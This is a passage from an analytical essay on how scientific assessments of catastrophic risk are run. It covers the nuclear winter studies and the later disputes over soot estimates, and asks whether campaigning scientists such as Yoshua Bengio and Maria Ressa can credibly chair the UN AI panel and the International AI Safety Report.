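But outsiders had to take the value of that meeting on trust. The organisers chose whom to invite, and they did not publish a record of objections and replies like the one the IPCC now posts. When the conference opened, a sceptical physicist who hadn't seen the draft could read about frozen continents in a Sunday magazine but could not look up the assumptions about smoke. Reviewers could point out the model's largest weakness, its lack of winds, but someone had to build a better model to find out how much that mattered.

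Sagan (1983), who was by then campaigning against the arms race, rightly argued in *Foreign Affairs* that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence" than other claims. In the same article he called for cutting the world's strategic arsenals to a small percentage of their size. He cited the TTAPS paper as still "in press", so his readers could not yet check whether it met those standards.

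The National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academies, was already preparing its own report. Two days before the TTAPS paper came out, a reviewer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (1983), which designs nuclear weapons, wrote to the council. The reviewer advised that the report should be a very preliminary and heavily qualified assessment, and should not present the numbers as quantitatively valid. The laboratory had an interest in playing down nuclear winter, but the advice was sensible given how little anyone knew about urban smoke in 1983.

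### Four checks on the claim

Between 1985 and 1988, three panels assessed the nuclear winter research, including one from SCOPE, the environmental committee of the International Council of Scientific Unions. In the same period, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, climate modellers at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, repeated the calculation. Schneider later helped write the IPCC's first guidance on uncertainty.

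| Body | Method | Finding | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Research Council, 1985 | Committee review, based on a war of 6,500 megatons that produces 180 million tonnes of smoke | A clear possibility of severe effects on much of the northern temperate zone's land | Effects could be mild if important quantities lay near the harmless end of their ranges |
| SCOPE, 1985–86 | About 300 scientists from more than 30 countries reviewed climate models and the effects on crops | Famine could kill more people than the explosions, including in countries that nobody attacked | Mainly how much smoke there would be and how much of it rain would soon remove |
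| Thompson and Schneider, 1986 | Three-dimensional model with winds, seasons and oceans | Cooling more like autumn than winter, but still dangerous for harvests | Amount of smoke still uncertain; a global apocalypse very improbable |
| UN expert group, 1988 | Review of existing research | A major nuclear war would carry a high risk of global environmental disruption | Remaining doubts unlikely to overturn the general conclusion |

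The predicted cooling shrank the most, because in a three-dimensional model winds bring air from the oceans, which hold so much heat that they cool slowly, and rain removes some of the smoke. Thompson and Schneider also found little support for the idea that nuclear winter might wipe out humanity, or for a sharp threshold for nuclear winter at around 100 megatons.

The later studies still supported the warning about food, because a harvest can fail with much less cooling than it takes to freeze the ground. Rice, for instance, may produce little grain after a few cold nights at the wrong point in its growth. The studies also supported the basic mechanism, in which a large amount of smoke high in the atmosphere would darken and cool the land. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) likewise concludes that the studies of the 1980s weakened the case for the most extreme predictions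 but supported the general one.

The TTAPS scientists conceded less. In their 1990 paper *Climate and Smoke*, Turco, Toon and colleagues argued that the later corrections to their work had largely offset one another. Because they were judging their own results, this conclusion deserves less weight than it would from another group.

When the National Research Council announced its results in December 1984, an NBC reporter told viewers that the panel had "agreed with Sagan", in a broadcast excerpted by Retro Report. This overstated the agreement, because the committee had found a clear possibility of severe effects but had not predicted them. The National Academies also published the committee's warning that global models could not yet represent in detail the cloud processes that remove most smoke from the air.

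The checks were also only partly independent. *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I* (Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues, 1986) was the physical half of the SCOPE study. Two of the six people who wrote it, Ackerman and Turco, had co-written the 1983 TTAPS paper, and a third, Paul Crutzen, had first proposed the idea. A fourth, Michael MacCracken, worked at Livermore, so the team wasn't drawn from one side alone, but its agreement with TTAPS was not a completely separate opinion.

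Soviet support was weaker evidence than it looked, because it relied on American work and so wasn't independent confirmation from a rival superpower. Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov in Moscow reported severe cooling in 1983, using a three-dimensional model they had adapted from an American climate model. They also took their smoke scenario from the American work.

### How much soot reaches the stratosphere

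Research slowed after the Cold War and picked up again in 2007, when Brian Toon, the climate scientist Alan Robock of Rutgers University and colleagues studied smaller wars. They estimated that if India and Pakistan exploded 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs, fires would send about 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. In their climate model, the soot cooled the world by more than 1 degree for several years.

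In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, examined the same war and found almost no lasting effect on the global climate. They simulated the fire itself, including how it spread and how high its smoke rose. In their simulation, only about 0.2 million tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere, roughly a twenty-fifth of the other group's figure.

Robock, Toon and others objected that Reisner's group at Los Alamos had modelled an area based on suburban Atlanta, which has much less to burn than the centre of a South Asian city. They argued that with so little fuel, the simulated fire could not become a firestorm, in which many fires merge and the rising air draws in wind from all sides. Reisner's group then simulated a fire with much denser fuel and produced what they called a firestorm, but still found that little of the soot reached the stratosphere.

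The Second World War offers evidence for both sides. The bombing of Hamburg in 1943 caused a firestorm whose plume rose an estimated 9 to 12 kilometres, and Hiroshima had a firestorm too. But the fire in Nagasaki covered only about a quarter as much area as Hiroshima's, according to the National Academies, perhaps because hills shielded some buildings from the heat and there was less to burn. An atomic bomb evidently doesn't always start a firestorm, and two cities are too few to show how often it would.

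Moisture also matters, because water vapour releases heat when it condenses in a plume, which can lift the smoke several kilometres higher. In a 2020 study, a team at Livermore found negligible effects on climate when plumes stayed between 2 and 4 kilometres, and increasingly large effects as fires grew more intense. This result suggests that both groups could be right about the kind of city each had in mind.

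The Australian wildfires of 2019–20 gave scientists a chance to measure how much smoke rises from very large fires. The committee that wrote the 2025 report combined several satellite estimates:

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Fine particles produced at the surface | 7.5 ± 5.0 million tonnes |
| Particles that reached the stratosphere | 1.1 ± 0.9 million tonnes |
| Share that reached the stratosphere | 0.28 ± 0.27 |

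The committee calculated the share by averaging the results from many random combinations of the first two estimates. Dividing 1.1 by 7.5 gives about 15%, so even the central value depends on the method. The true share could be anything from almost nothing to more than half. The fires prove that large amounts of smoke can enter the stratosphere and continue to rise, since satellites followed it from 14 to 30 kilometres over about two months. But these were forest fires, and not all were intense enough to lift smoke that high.

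### Weapons laboratories and universities

According to Ross, studies mostly agree that the world would cool substantially if enough soot got high into the atmosphere, but they conflict over whether that much soot would get there. He thinks the sides correspond to the scientists' employers, with researchers at universities and civilian agencies generally finding severe effects and those at the weapons laboratories generally questioning them. Ross argues that the laboratories benefit from a military strategy that keeps the threat of a first strike credible. That threat would be less credible if the strike could starve the attacking country's own population.

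This is a good reason to examine the laboratories' assumptions closely, but it doesn't show which assumptions are wrong. Many university researchers also hope their work will discourage nuclear war, and Ross accepts that neither side is politically neutral. The Livermore study fits his division badly, since a weapons laboratory found that intense enough fires could affect the climate.

Ross complains that the laboratories don't collaborate with the university scientists who have studied the subject for decades. Two groups that work separately, sharing neither staff nor software, are less likely to make the same mistake. But when their results differ by a factor of 25, they need to run both models on the same city to find out why.

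### The 2025 review

In 2021, the US Congress asked for a new study. The National Academies disclose at the front of their report that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the weapons laboratories, paid for it. The committee first examined classified modelling of nuclear fires, which outsiders cannot check. It then reviewed the open research on the whole chain from explosions to famine, except for radioactive fallout, which Congress had excluded.

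The committee proposed four wars for future studies to model, with 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one. Some earlier studies had assumed arsenals of tens of thousands of warheads, which no longer exist, or had assumed that countries would fire every warhead they had. The committee thought it more realistic that a country would fire about half of its arsenal.

The committee did no modelling of its own and largely avoided ranking the existing studies. It concluded that there were too many gaps to predict precisely what any given war would do to the environment or society. The agency's funding doesn't seem to have led the committee to favour the agency's laboratories. But an official could not have learned from the report whether 5 million tonnes or 0.2 million was more plausible. The committee could have used expert elicitation to show what its members thought, without claiming to have settled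 the question.

According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the committee urged researchers when it released the report to focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes". That advice is reasonable for scenarios involving arsenals that no longer exist, but governments also need to know the worst plausible outcome of wars that could still happen. The IPCC now publishes storylines for unlikely disasters for the same reason.

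### Models that share assumptions

In 2019 Joshua Coupe and colleagues, including Robock and Toon, used two modern climate models to simulate the effects of a war between the United States and Russia. Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update* describes the study as a replay of TTAPS. Both models produced summer temperatures below freezing over much of the northern hemisphere. This is good evidence that the severe cooling in TTAPS was not an artifact of its one-dimensional model.

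But the researchers started both models with 150 million tonnes of soot already high in the atmosphere. The models could therefore confirm what the soot would do once it was there, but not whether it would get there. On whether soot would reach that height, the second model's agreement adds no more evidence than that of Goldman's blind follower.

Much of the field shares other assumptions, and not all of them exaggerate the danger. Some simulations have treated smoke in the stratosphere as pure black carbon, which absorbs a lot of sunlight and so rises quickly and stays up longer. A model reproduced the rise of the Australian smoke with only about 2.5% black carbon. City smoke may well contain more, but nobody knows how much.

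The nuclear war studies have left out chlorine reactions on the surfaces of smoke particles. Research on the Australian fires suggests that these reactions destroy ozone. Their models could therefore all be underestimating ozone loss, much as earlier models failed to predict the Antarctic ozone hole.

The National Academies recommend a series of model intercomparison projects, like those that climate scientists use. In each project, several teams would give their models the same inputs, so any differences in the results must come from the models. The projects would run in sequence. Those on fires would give climate modellers high and low estimates of smoke, and the climate modellers would then give crop researchers a range of temperatures. This should show which step causes most of the disagreement, but it would not reveal a process that every model omits.

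Scientists need measurements of the individual steps to test the nuclear winter theory. In 1986, researchers flew aircraft through the smoke of a test fire in California to measure how much smoke there was and how much light it blocked (Science Musings, 1986). Volcanic eruptions show how long fine particles stay in the stratosphere and how far they cool the ground. A brush fire and a volcano differ from a burning city, so each tests only part of the theory. The committee called for more field measurements of emissions from urban and suburban fires, which would address one of the theory's weakest parts.

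### The UN panel on the effects of nuclear war

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly established a new panel to study the physical and social consequences of nuclear war. The last such UN study was in 1988, according to the UN's announcement of the panel's members. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote in favour. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against, and the others abstained, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*. The other governments' reluctance may limit the panel's influence, but it is not evidence about how nuclear war would affect the climate.

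The Secretary-General appointed 21 experts, who serve in a personal capacity under the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto. UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* lists fallout among their subjects, so their remit is wider than the American committee's. They planned to meet every three months from September 2025. In April 2026 they consulted governments and other groups in New York, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026). They are due to report to the General Assembly in 2027.

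The UN panel's members have different backgrounds. Manvendra Dubey is a climate scientist at Los Alamos, according to New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact*. The deputy chair, Masao Tomonaga, survived the bombing of Nagasaki. He told reporters that the panel hoped to show through science that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*. That claim goes well beyond what the assessments of the 1980s found, and it is awkward for an assessor to announce a conclusion before doing the work. The panel's report will be more credible if it records where members such as Dubey and Tomonaga disagree.

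Seven working groups are doing the research, which includes examining existing papers. If they mostly review studies that earlier panels and the National Academies have already read, a similar conclusion in 2027 would not be another independent repetition. The panel could add more by persuading the Los Alamos and Rutgers groups to simulate the same city, with the same buildings and weather, and publishing both results.

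## Scientists who lead assessments and also campaign

Masao Tomonaga announced what he hoped the UN's nuclear war panel would show before the panel had done the research. Other scientists already had evidence when they spoke out, but some of them were also helping to run assessments that governments expected to be impartial. How much this should worry an outsider depends on what the scientist did in public and what office they held at the time.

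### Reporting, warning, recommending and campaigning

A scientist who has learned something alarming can do four things about it. In the case of CFCs, they would look like this:

- Reporting a finding: chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone.
- Warning: if factories keep making CFCs, more people will get skin cancer.
- Recommending a policy: governments should ban CFCs in spray cans.
- Campaigning: signing appeals, lobbying legislators, marching, or founding an organisation to get the ban passed.

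Even a warning contains a value judgement, but hardly anyone disputes that skin cancer is bad. A recommendation also depends on the policy's cost and who pays, and people who agree about the chemistry can disagree about both.

Researchers draw the boundaries in different places. *Controversy matters* describes a scheme by the climate scientist Simon Donner that places messages on a continuum according to how much value judgement they contain. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) separates advocacy, which mostly uses conventional channels such as advice to policymakers, from activism, which means direct public action such as protests.

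The IPCC's reports must be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. The UN AI panel has adopted almost the same wording, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Authors can follow the rule by writing conditional statements. In 2018, for example, the IPCC reported that limiting warming to 1.5 degrees would require carbon dioxide emissions to reach net zero around 2050. It left governments to decide whether to aim for 1.5 degrees.

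The rule is much less clear about what a chair may say in a speech or an interview. In 2009 a reporter asked Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chairman, about a campaign to lower carbon dioxide to 350 parts per million. He said he could not take a position as chairman but fully supported the goal as a human being. The following year, the InterAcademy Council warned that advocacy by the IPCC's leaders could only hurt its credibility, and asked for guidelines on who could speak for the panel and how.

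### Rowland, Sagan, Schneider and Watson

| Scientist | Office in an assessment | What he did in public |
|---|---|---|
| Sherwood Rowland | None at first; later a member of the Ozone Trends Panel | Campaigned for a ban on CFCs in spray cans |
| Carl Sagan | None | Campaigned for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals |
| Stephen Schneider | Author for several IPCC reports | Warned about climate change and supported policies to limit it |
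| Robert Watson | Chair of the IPCC, 1997–2002 | Presented its findings and warned about them |

Rowland and Molina called for an end to CFC releases within months of publishing their 1974 paper, and Rowland then made the case to legislators. An aerosol executive suggested that the KGB was behind the criticism of CFCs. Rowland was campaigning on his own hypothesis, but the US National Academy of Sciences assessed it, rather than Rowland himself. When he later joined the Ozone Trends Panel, he had been publicly committed for more than a decade. The panel attributed most of the steep ozone loss in the satellite record to a faulty instrument, a result that a campaigner would not have wanted.

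Police arrested Sagan at protests against nuclear testing in Nevada in the 1980s. He didn't run any of the bodies that assessed nuclear winter, so his campaign gave readers more reason to check the TTAPS paper, which he co-wrote, than to distrust the National Research Council. His record as a forecaster suffered in 1991, when he warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might rise high enough to disrupt farming in Asia, and most of it stayed low.

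In a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine, Schneider said that he and his colleagues had to tell the whole truth as scientists, with all the caveats, but as human beings also wanted to make the world better, which meant getting media coverage with scary scenarios and few doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" and said each scientist had to find a balance between being effective and being honest. He hoped this meant being both, but critics often left that part out when they quoted him. The full passage still describes a real temptation to leave out doubts, and the uncertainty scales he later helped design for the IPCC make it harder for scientists to do so.

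Watson's case shows that a chair can attract accusations of bias without campaigning. In February 2001 an ExxonMobil lobbyist sent the White House a memo describing Watson as hand-picked by Al Gore, and asked whether the United States could have him replaced. An environmental group published the memo in April 2002, shortly before governments voted on the next chair. The Bush administration backed Pachauri, who won by 76 votes to 49. The memo doesn't prove that ExxonMobil decided the election, since many developing countries wanted a chair from the developing world. Pachauri was no quieter as chair than Watson, as his answer about 350 parts per million shows.

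### Yoshua Bengio

None of those four chaired an assessment while campaigning for particular policies on the same subject. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs another. He was already a public advocate when governments commissioned the AI Safety Report in November 2023, and he has continued since:

- In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful AI systems for at least six months.
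- In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
- In May 2024, within days of the interim AI Safety Report, he and 24 colleagues published an article in *Science* which argued that governments must be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable AI and, if necessary, halt it.
- In 2025 he signed a call for international "red lines" on AI, and another for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support.

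In 2025 Bengio also founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system meant to explain the world without pursuing goals of its own. According to the World Economic Forum's *Yoshua Bengio* page, LawZero's supporters include the Gates Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Founders Pledge. LawZero doesn't sell AI systems, but policymakers will have more reason to support it if they come to believe that today's AI agents are too dangerous.

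When Bengio presented the UN AI panel's preliminary report on 1 July 2026, he explained how he separates his roles. According to the UN's automatic transcript, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not said whether an international body should analyse AI models before companies release them. Bengio replied that the panel's role is not to make recommendations, because that would politicise its work. He later said that mixing truth with preferences distorts the truth, and cited the wrangling over the IPCC's summaries. He added that he and his co-chair are both very active in policy discussions outside the UN.

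Twelve weeks later, Bengio answered the reporter's question in a different role when he addressed the UN Security Council. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* says that developers should have to convince independent experts that a system is safe before training it and again before releasing it. It also asks for licensing, compulsory liability insurance and the reporting of all security incidents, and urges states to agree that nobody should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm.

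This is consistent with what he said in July, and it would be odd if he alone had to keep quiet about AI policy. But in the published text of the speech, he doesn't mention either of his offices or tell the Council that the proposals are his own. He has been clearer elsewhere. For example, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* describes him as speaking as an AI researcher, not as chair of the AI Safety Report.

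Truth and preferences are also harder to separate than Bengio suggests. In a podcast interview from 80,000 Hours (2026), *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, he said that even a 1% chance of something going "really, really bad" was not acceptable to him. An assessment might find that the chance is 1%, but it can't determine whether that is acceptable. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases might accept it. A chair who finds it intolerable will probably want to give that danger more space in the report, and could do so while keeping every number accurate.

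### Maria Ressa

Ressa co-founded the news site Rappler and has long campaigned against disinformation on social media. In September 2025 she announced the call for red lines at the UN General Assembly. The panel's members elected her and Bengio co-chairs the following March, so they presumably knew that both were advocates.

As co-chair, she told reporters that the panel gives facts and doesn't prescribe policy. At one point she made clear that she was not speaking as chair, then suggested that citizens should take up the issue if governments failed to act. On other occasions it was less clear whether she was speaking as chair. In a statement that the United Nations released with the preliminary report, she said that the risks "to our species" were too high. In *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, Kawamori quotes her describing the difficulty of telling fact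 from fiction as an "information Armageddon".

At the July briefing she also said that the most urgent change in governance was to move from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it, and she presented this as the report's strongest "directional claim". It is effectively a recommendation, whoever makes it, and platforms or governments that prefer to police individual posts would have good reason to object.

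### The case against a campaigning chair

Earl Holland, a university communications officer whom *Communication Gap* quotes, says that part of scientists' credibility comes from the notion that they judge impartially, and that taking a side tests it. Applied to chairs, the objection has four premises:

1. A chair who has campaigned for a policy has something to lose if the evidence turns against it.
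2. This commitment influences which authors, topics and studies the chair favours, even if the chair tries to be fair.
3. The chair has enough power for that influence to change the result.
4. Audiences know about the campaign and believe the result less.

If the first three are true, the assessment deserves less credibility. The fourth concerns only how credible the assessment seems, and could be true of a perfectly fair one.

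Many scientists who never campaign also have a stake in whether a danger is serious. A researcher who has published 20 papers on it will not want to learn that it is trivial. Campaigning raises that stake by making a change of mind more public and, if the campaign has attracted donors, more expensive.

But experts may also campaign because of what they found. Rowland discovered a danger and then asked for a ban. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio says he had been a "huge proponent" of AI's benefits and found it hard to change his mind. This makes it less likely that he was looking for evidence to support an old fear. He also says that love for his children forced him to change it. That is a respectable motive for looking harder at the evidence, but it doesn't support his conclusion. An outsider should also avoid counting Bengio twice, because a speech in which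 he agrees with an assessment he chairs adds little support for it.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, offer some evidence that members' commitments affected the choice of topics. They think the report emphasised the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk, and covered the harms and inequalities of existing systems much more thinly. This emphasis, they write, mirrors the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but they object that the panel gave no account of how it ranked its topics, so readers can't tell whether the emphasis came from considered judgement or from who was on the panel. A bias would produce this pattern, but so would a correct judgement that catastrophe is the most serious problem. Dignum belonged to the UN advisory body that recommended creating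 the panel, so she is hard to dismiss as an opponent of the idea.

The chair's commitments should influence a report less if other people control the text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that the contributing experts "collectively had full discretion" over its content under Bengio's leadership. Ressa told reporters that 40 scientists who have to agree move towards the centre, and that the UN report therefore contained the "floor" of their concern. The history of the IPCC's sea-level projections makes this plausible. But both descriptions come from the people whose influence is in question, and a chair can affect a report just by deciding what the group discusses first.

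Another reply, made in *What is the role of scientists in meeting the environmental challenges*, is that scientists' credibility might suffer just as much if they failed to advocate when they judged a threat to be extreme. An official could reasonably ask why the chemists had said nothing if CFCs were so dangerous. At the July briefing, an AFP reporter made a related point, saying that the IPCC had spent years describing the science and "it didn't work". Bengio answered that the UN had created a separate Global Dialogue for governments to decide on policy.

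This reply works better for researchers than for chairs. If Rowland had kept quiet in 1974, few others could have made his case, but when a chair declines to recommend policies, every other expert in the field can still do so.

### Experiments on advocacy and trust

In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested the claim about audiences directly. They showed Americans the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview. The post varied between participants, from a description of new evidence to a call for a particular policy. The sample was nationally representative and included 1,235 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*.

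Wilson stayed credible when he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, urged action in general, and even asked for lower emissions from coal-fired power plants. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants. The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, by one of the researchers, adds that conservatives found him less credible whether or not he advocated anything. The team had not tested openly partisan statements, and Wilson was an older white man, so the public may accept more advocacy from him than from other scientists. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) quotes a commentary in which Donner warned scientists not to treat the results as a "green light" to say anything they liked.

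Partisan statements can do much more damage. In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. The following summer Floyd Zhang ran an experiment, published in 2023, in which some of 4,260 Americans read about the endorsement and others read about the journal's new visual design. Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less, requested fewer of its articles on Covid vaccines, and trusted scientists in general less. Biden supporters' trust rose slightly at most, and Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed opinions of the candidates. *Nature* responded with an editorial that defended making endorsements when the occasion demands it.

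The newest experiments are by Thürmer and colleagues. Each participant read short profiles of two environmental scientists and rated both.

| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Result for the activist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 491 Americans | Attends rallies and writes to politicians, versus gives lectures and talks to the media | Slightly less competent and more hypocritical; equally persuasive |
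| 2025 | 636 Americans | Takes part in civil disobedience, versus only teaches and does research | Less competent and more hypocritical; less trust in the field as well |

The effect in the first experiment was small, about 0.15 standard deviations. Thürmer and colleagues also review an earlier experiment in which scientists whose opinion articles suggested education campaigns gained credibility compared with those who only gave information. The gain disappeared when the scientists recommended regulation. Bengio's proposals for licensing and compulsory insurance are forms of regulation.

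Surveys show that most people don't object to advocacy by scientists in principle. *Informal Education is Essential to Physics* (2025) reports a study of 68 countries in which average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a five-point scale. People rated scientists' competence highly and their integrity, benevolence and openness moderately. Thürmer and colleagues cite a global figure of 54% in favor of advocacy by scientists and 20% opposed. In the United States, 67% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans thought scientists should take an active role in policy debates. An average can therefore hide a serious loss of trust in one party, which matters if that party is in government.

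These results suggest that a chair can lose a little credibility by recommending ordinary policies, and a lot with one political side by endorsing a politician. They are only a rough guide, because the participants were members of the public judging strangers, whereas assessments are mainly for officials. Nobody seems to have tested how officials react to a report whose chair campaigns. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, points out that advocates can also lose credibility with their peers. A chair who did might find it harder to recruit authors who disagree with him.

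Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* mentions Bengio's "existential risk advocacy" while criticising how the UN AI panel defines AI. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* recognises that allegations of bias can undermine even a fully competent panel's report, although who writes a definition doesn't affect whether it is right.

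### Safeguards

The UN AI panel requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. Tucker and colleagues found no declarations from individual members in the preliminary report. They describe three existing models:

- The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' forms in a searchable database.
- The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports.
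- The IPCC keeps individual forms confidential, and a standing committee reviews them.

They recommend publishing the details for each member. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) strengthened the case for this in September by reporting close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Public forms would let outsiders check such a report. The forms would add less about campaigning, which is already public, and the IPCC's policy doesn't count a strong opinion as a conflict.

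Recusal means that a member with an interest in a question steps aside while others settle it. Tucker and colleagues want a standing committee with rules for this. Bengio could easily step aside while colleagues assessed research on Scientist AI, for instance, but not while they assessed how dangerous AI is, because that question comes up throughout the report.

Two chairs can check each other if they disagree. An early draft of the UN resolution, quoted in ICC (2025), had the Secretary-General appointing one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members instead elected Bengio, a Canadian, and Ressa, a Filipino, which gives the panel some of that geographical balance. But both backed the call for red lines, so neither is well placed to notice if the other overstates the need for them. A co-chair who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe would be a better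 check. Some members have interests on the other side. Four of the 40 work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

Assessment bodies can also limit the chair's power by giving authors the final say over the text or by shortening the chair's term. The InterAcademy Council wanted each IPCC chair to serve for only one assessment. But someone has to enforce such limits. At the IPCC, the member states make the rules on conflicts of interest and elect the chair, and Watson's defeat shows the danger of that arrangement when a government objects to the message. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the resolution that created the UN AI panel didn't set out how the panel should make its rules. This protects the panel from governments but may leave it to enforce its own rules.

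None of these safeguards limits what a chair says in public. A body could ask its chair to give only reports and warnings that the assessment supports during the term, and to leave recommendations to other people. Under that rule, the AI Safety Report might have lost Bengio as chair, since he would have had to choose between the job and his campaign. A milder rule would let him give the same speech to the Security Council if he began by saying that the proposals were his own and identified any claims that went beyond the assessments he leads.

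## How the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel on AI work

An assessment's rules determine how much its chair's opinions can affect it. Bengio makes the final decisions on the text of the AI Safety Report, a power that no IPCC chair has. He also co-chairs the UN AI panel, where he is one of 40 members. Governments help choose the report's advisers and the panel's members, but they don't approve the text of the report or what the panel publishes.

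### The 2024 rules

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the principles and procedures for the AI Safety Report. The chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, and makes the final decision on scope and content, "including wording in the final version". The secretariat advises the chair and handles administration.

The Expert Advisory Panel gives governments a voice but no control. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN nominated its first members, and the OECD joined later. Members should meet at least twice for each report to comment on drafts, with Bengio presiding. If they disagree about the content, the rules provide for four steps:

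1. The chair and the secretariat try to bring the members to a consensus.
2. If they fail, the chair decides.
3. The members see a near-final version.
4. Any member who still disagrees may have that view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

In one respect, this right to dissent is stronger than the IPCC's. The IPCC's lead authors have to record a differing view only if they consider it valid, whereas the AI Safety Report has to offer panel members the option of recording their dissent whatever the chair thinks of their arguments. But only these nominees have the right, and many of them are government officials. A senior adviser who thought the chapter on loss of control was wrong could try to persuade the chair or could withdraw, but the rules don't entitle advisers to a dissenting footnote.

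Under the rules, a report should also identify where experts agree, explain where and why they disagree, and make no policy recommendations. The process should be open, except where governments need to protect confidential or classified information.

### Whether the rules still apply

The 2024 rules covered only the interim report and the first full edition, and called for a review before any further reports. The UK government (2025) says the 2025 edition followed them. It is less clear which rules governed the 2026 edition. As of October 2025, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page listed only one update, a new list of panel members from July 2025.

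Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) briefly describe their procedure in the new edition. The writers "jointly had full discretion" over the content, and the chair, Bengio, had "ultimate responsibility" for the report. The description doesn't mention the right to a dissenting footnote. Presumably the old practice continued, and "full discretion" mainly means that governments could not dictate the text. If Bengio and most of his writers had disagreed about a sentence, the 2024 rules would have given him the final say, but it is unclear from the 2026 description who would have had it.

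### Printed dissent

One panel member, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe, has used the right to dissent. The interim edition of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) includes two notes by him on a page headed "Differing views".

In the first, Seoighe objected that the tone was too negative. He accepted that the report described the future of AI as open, but thought the language might suggest that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken the report's effect on policymakers. Richard Tol made much the same complaint about the IPCC's 2014 summary, but the summary does not mention it. Seoighe's objection appears in the report, so readers can compare it with the chapters.

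In his second note, he asked that later editions examine how generative AI affects education, the information people receive and democratic processes, and that they discuss regulation as well as technical remedies. He also called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission. The AI Safety Report has since narrowed its scope instead. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which the 2025 edition included.

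Neither note disputes a scientific finding, and the page includes no reply from the writers. A planner could learn from the page that one adviser found the report too gloomy, but not whether any adviser thought loss of control was much more or less likely than the text implied.

The contents lists of the 2025 and 2026 editions have no section for differing views, though members could have dissented in footnotes. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) includes a statement by the contributors that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Some disagreement is unsurprising among 96 contributors, but the statement would have been more useful if it had listed the major questions and how the contributors divided on them.

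| Edition | Contributors | Companies that reviewed it | Section for differing views | United States on the panel list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | 75 | None | Yes, with two notes by one member | Yes |
| January 2025 | 96 | 14 | No | Yes |
| February 2026 | More than 100 | 18 | No | No |

### Sources and interests

Under the 2024 rules, writers may cite high-quality work that has not been peer reviewed. Otherwise they would have little to say about the newest systems, because AI companies tend to describe their models in technical reports and blog posts. The interim edition, for example, cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and a web page about the company's video generator.

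To help readers judge such sources, the interim edition puts an asterisk beside every reference that an AI company published, and beside preprints if at least half of their authors work for one. The IPCC once asked its authors to mark sources that hadn't been peer reviewed, but they seldom did. The asterisk instead marks ties to AI companies, whether or not the source was peer reviewed. Those ties probably matter more here, because a company that measures its own model has an interest in the result.

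The rules are vaguer about people. Reports should be "transparent" about contributors' interests, and each edition lists an affiliation for nearly every contributor. The 2026 edition shows that Bengio works for LawZero, and the interim edition notes that Pascale Fung, a senior adviser, contributed before she took a job at Meta. But an affiliation doesn't reveal shareholdings, consulting fees or research grants, and none of the three editions' tables of contents includes a section for declarations of interest.

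### How the 2026 edition took shape

Thirty-three people wrote the 2026 International AI Safety Report under Bengio: two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and 24 others in the writing group. None lists an AI developer as an employer. Many work at universities, and others come from organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, such as Apollo Research, SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. People who join such organisations have usually already concluded that the risks deserve attention, so these writers' agreement that the risks are serious is weaker evidence.

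The draft went through two rounds of review:

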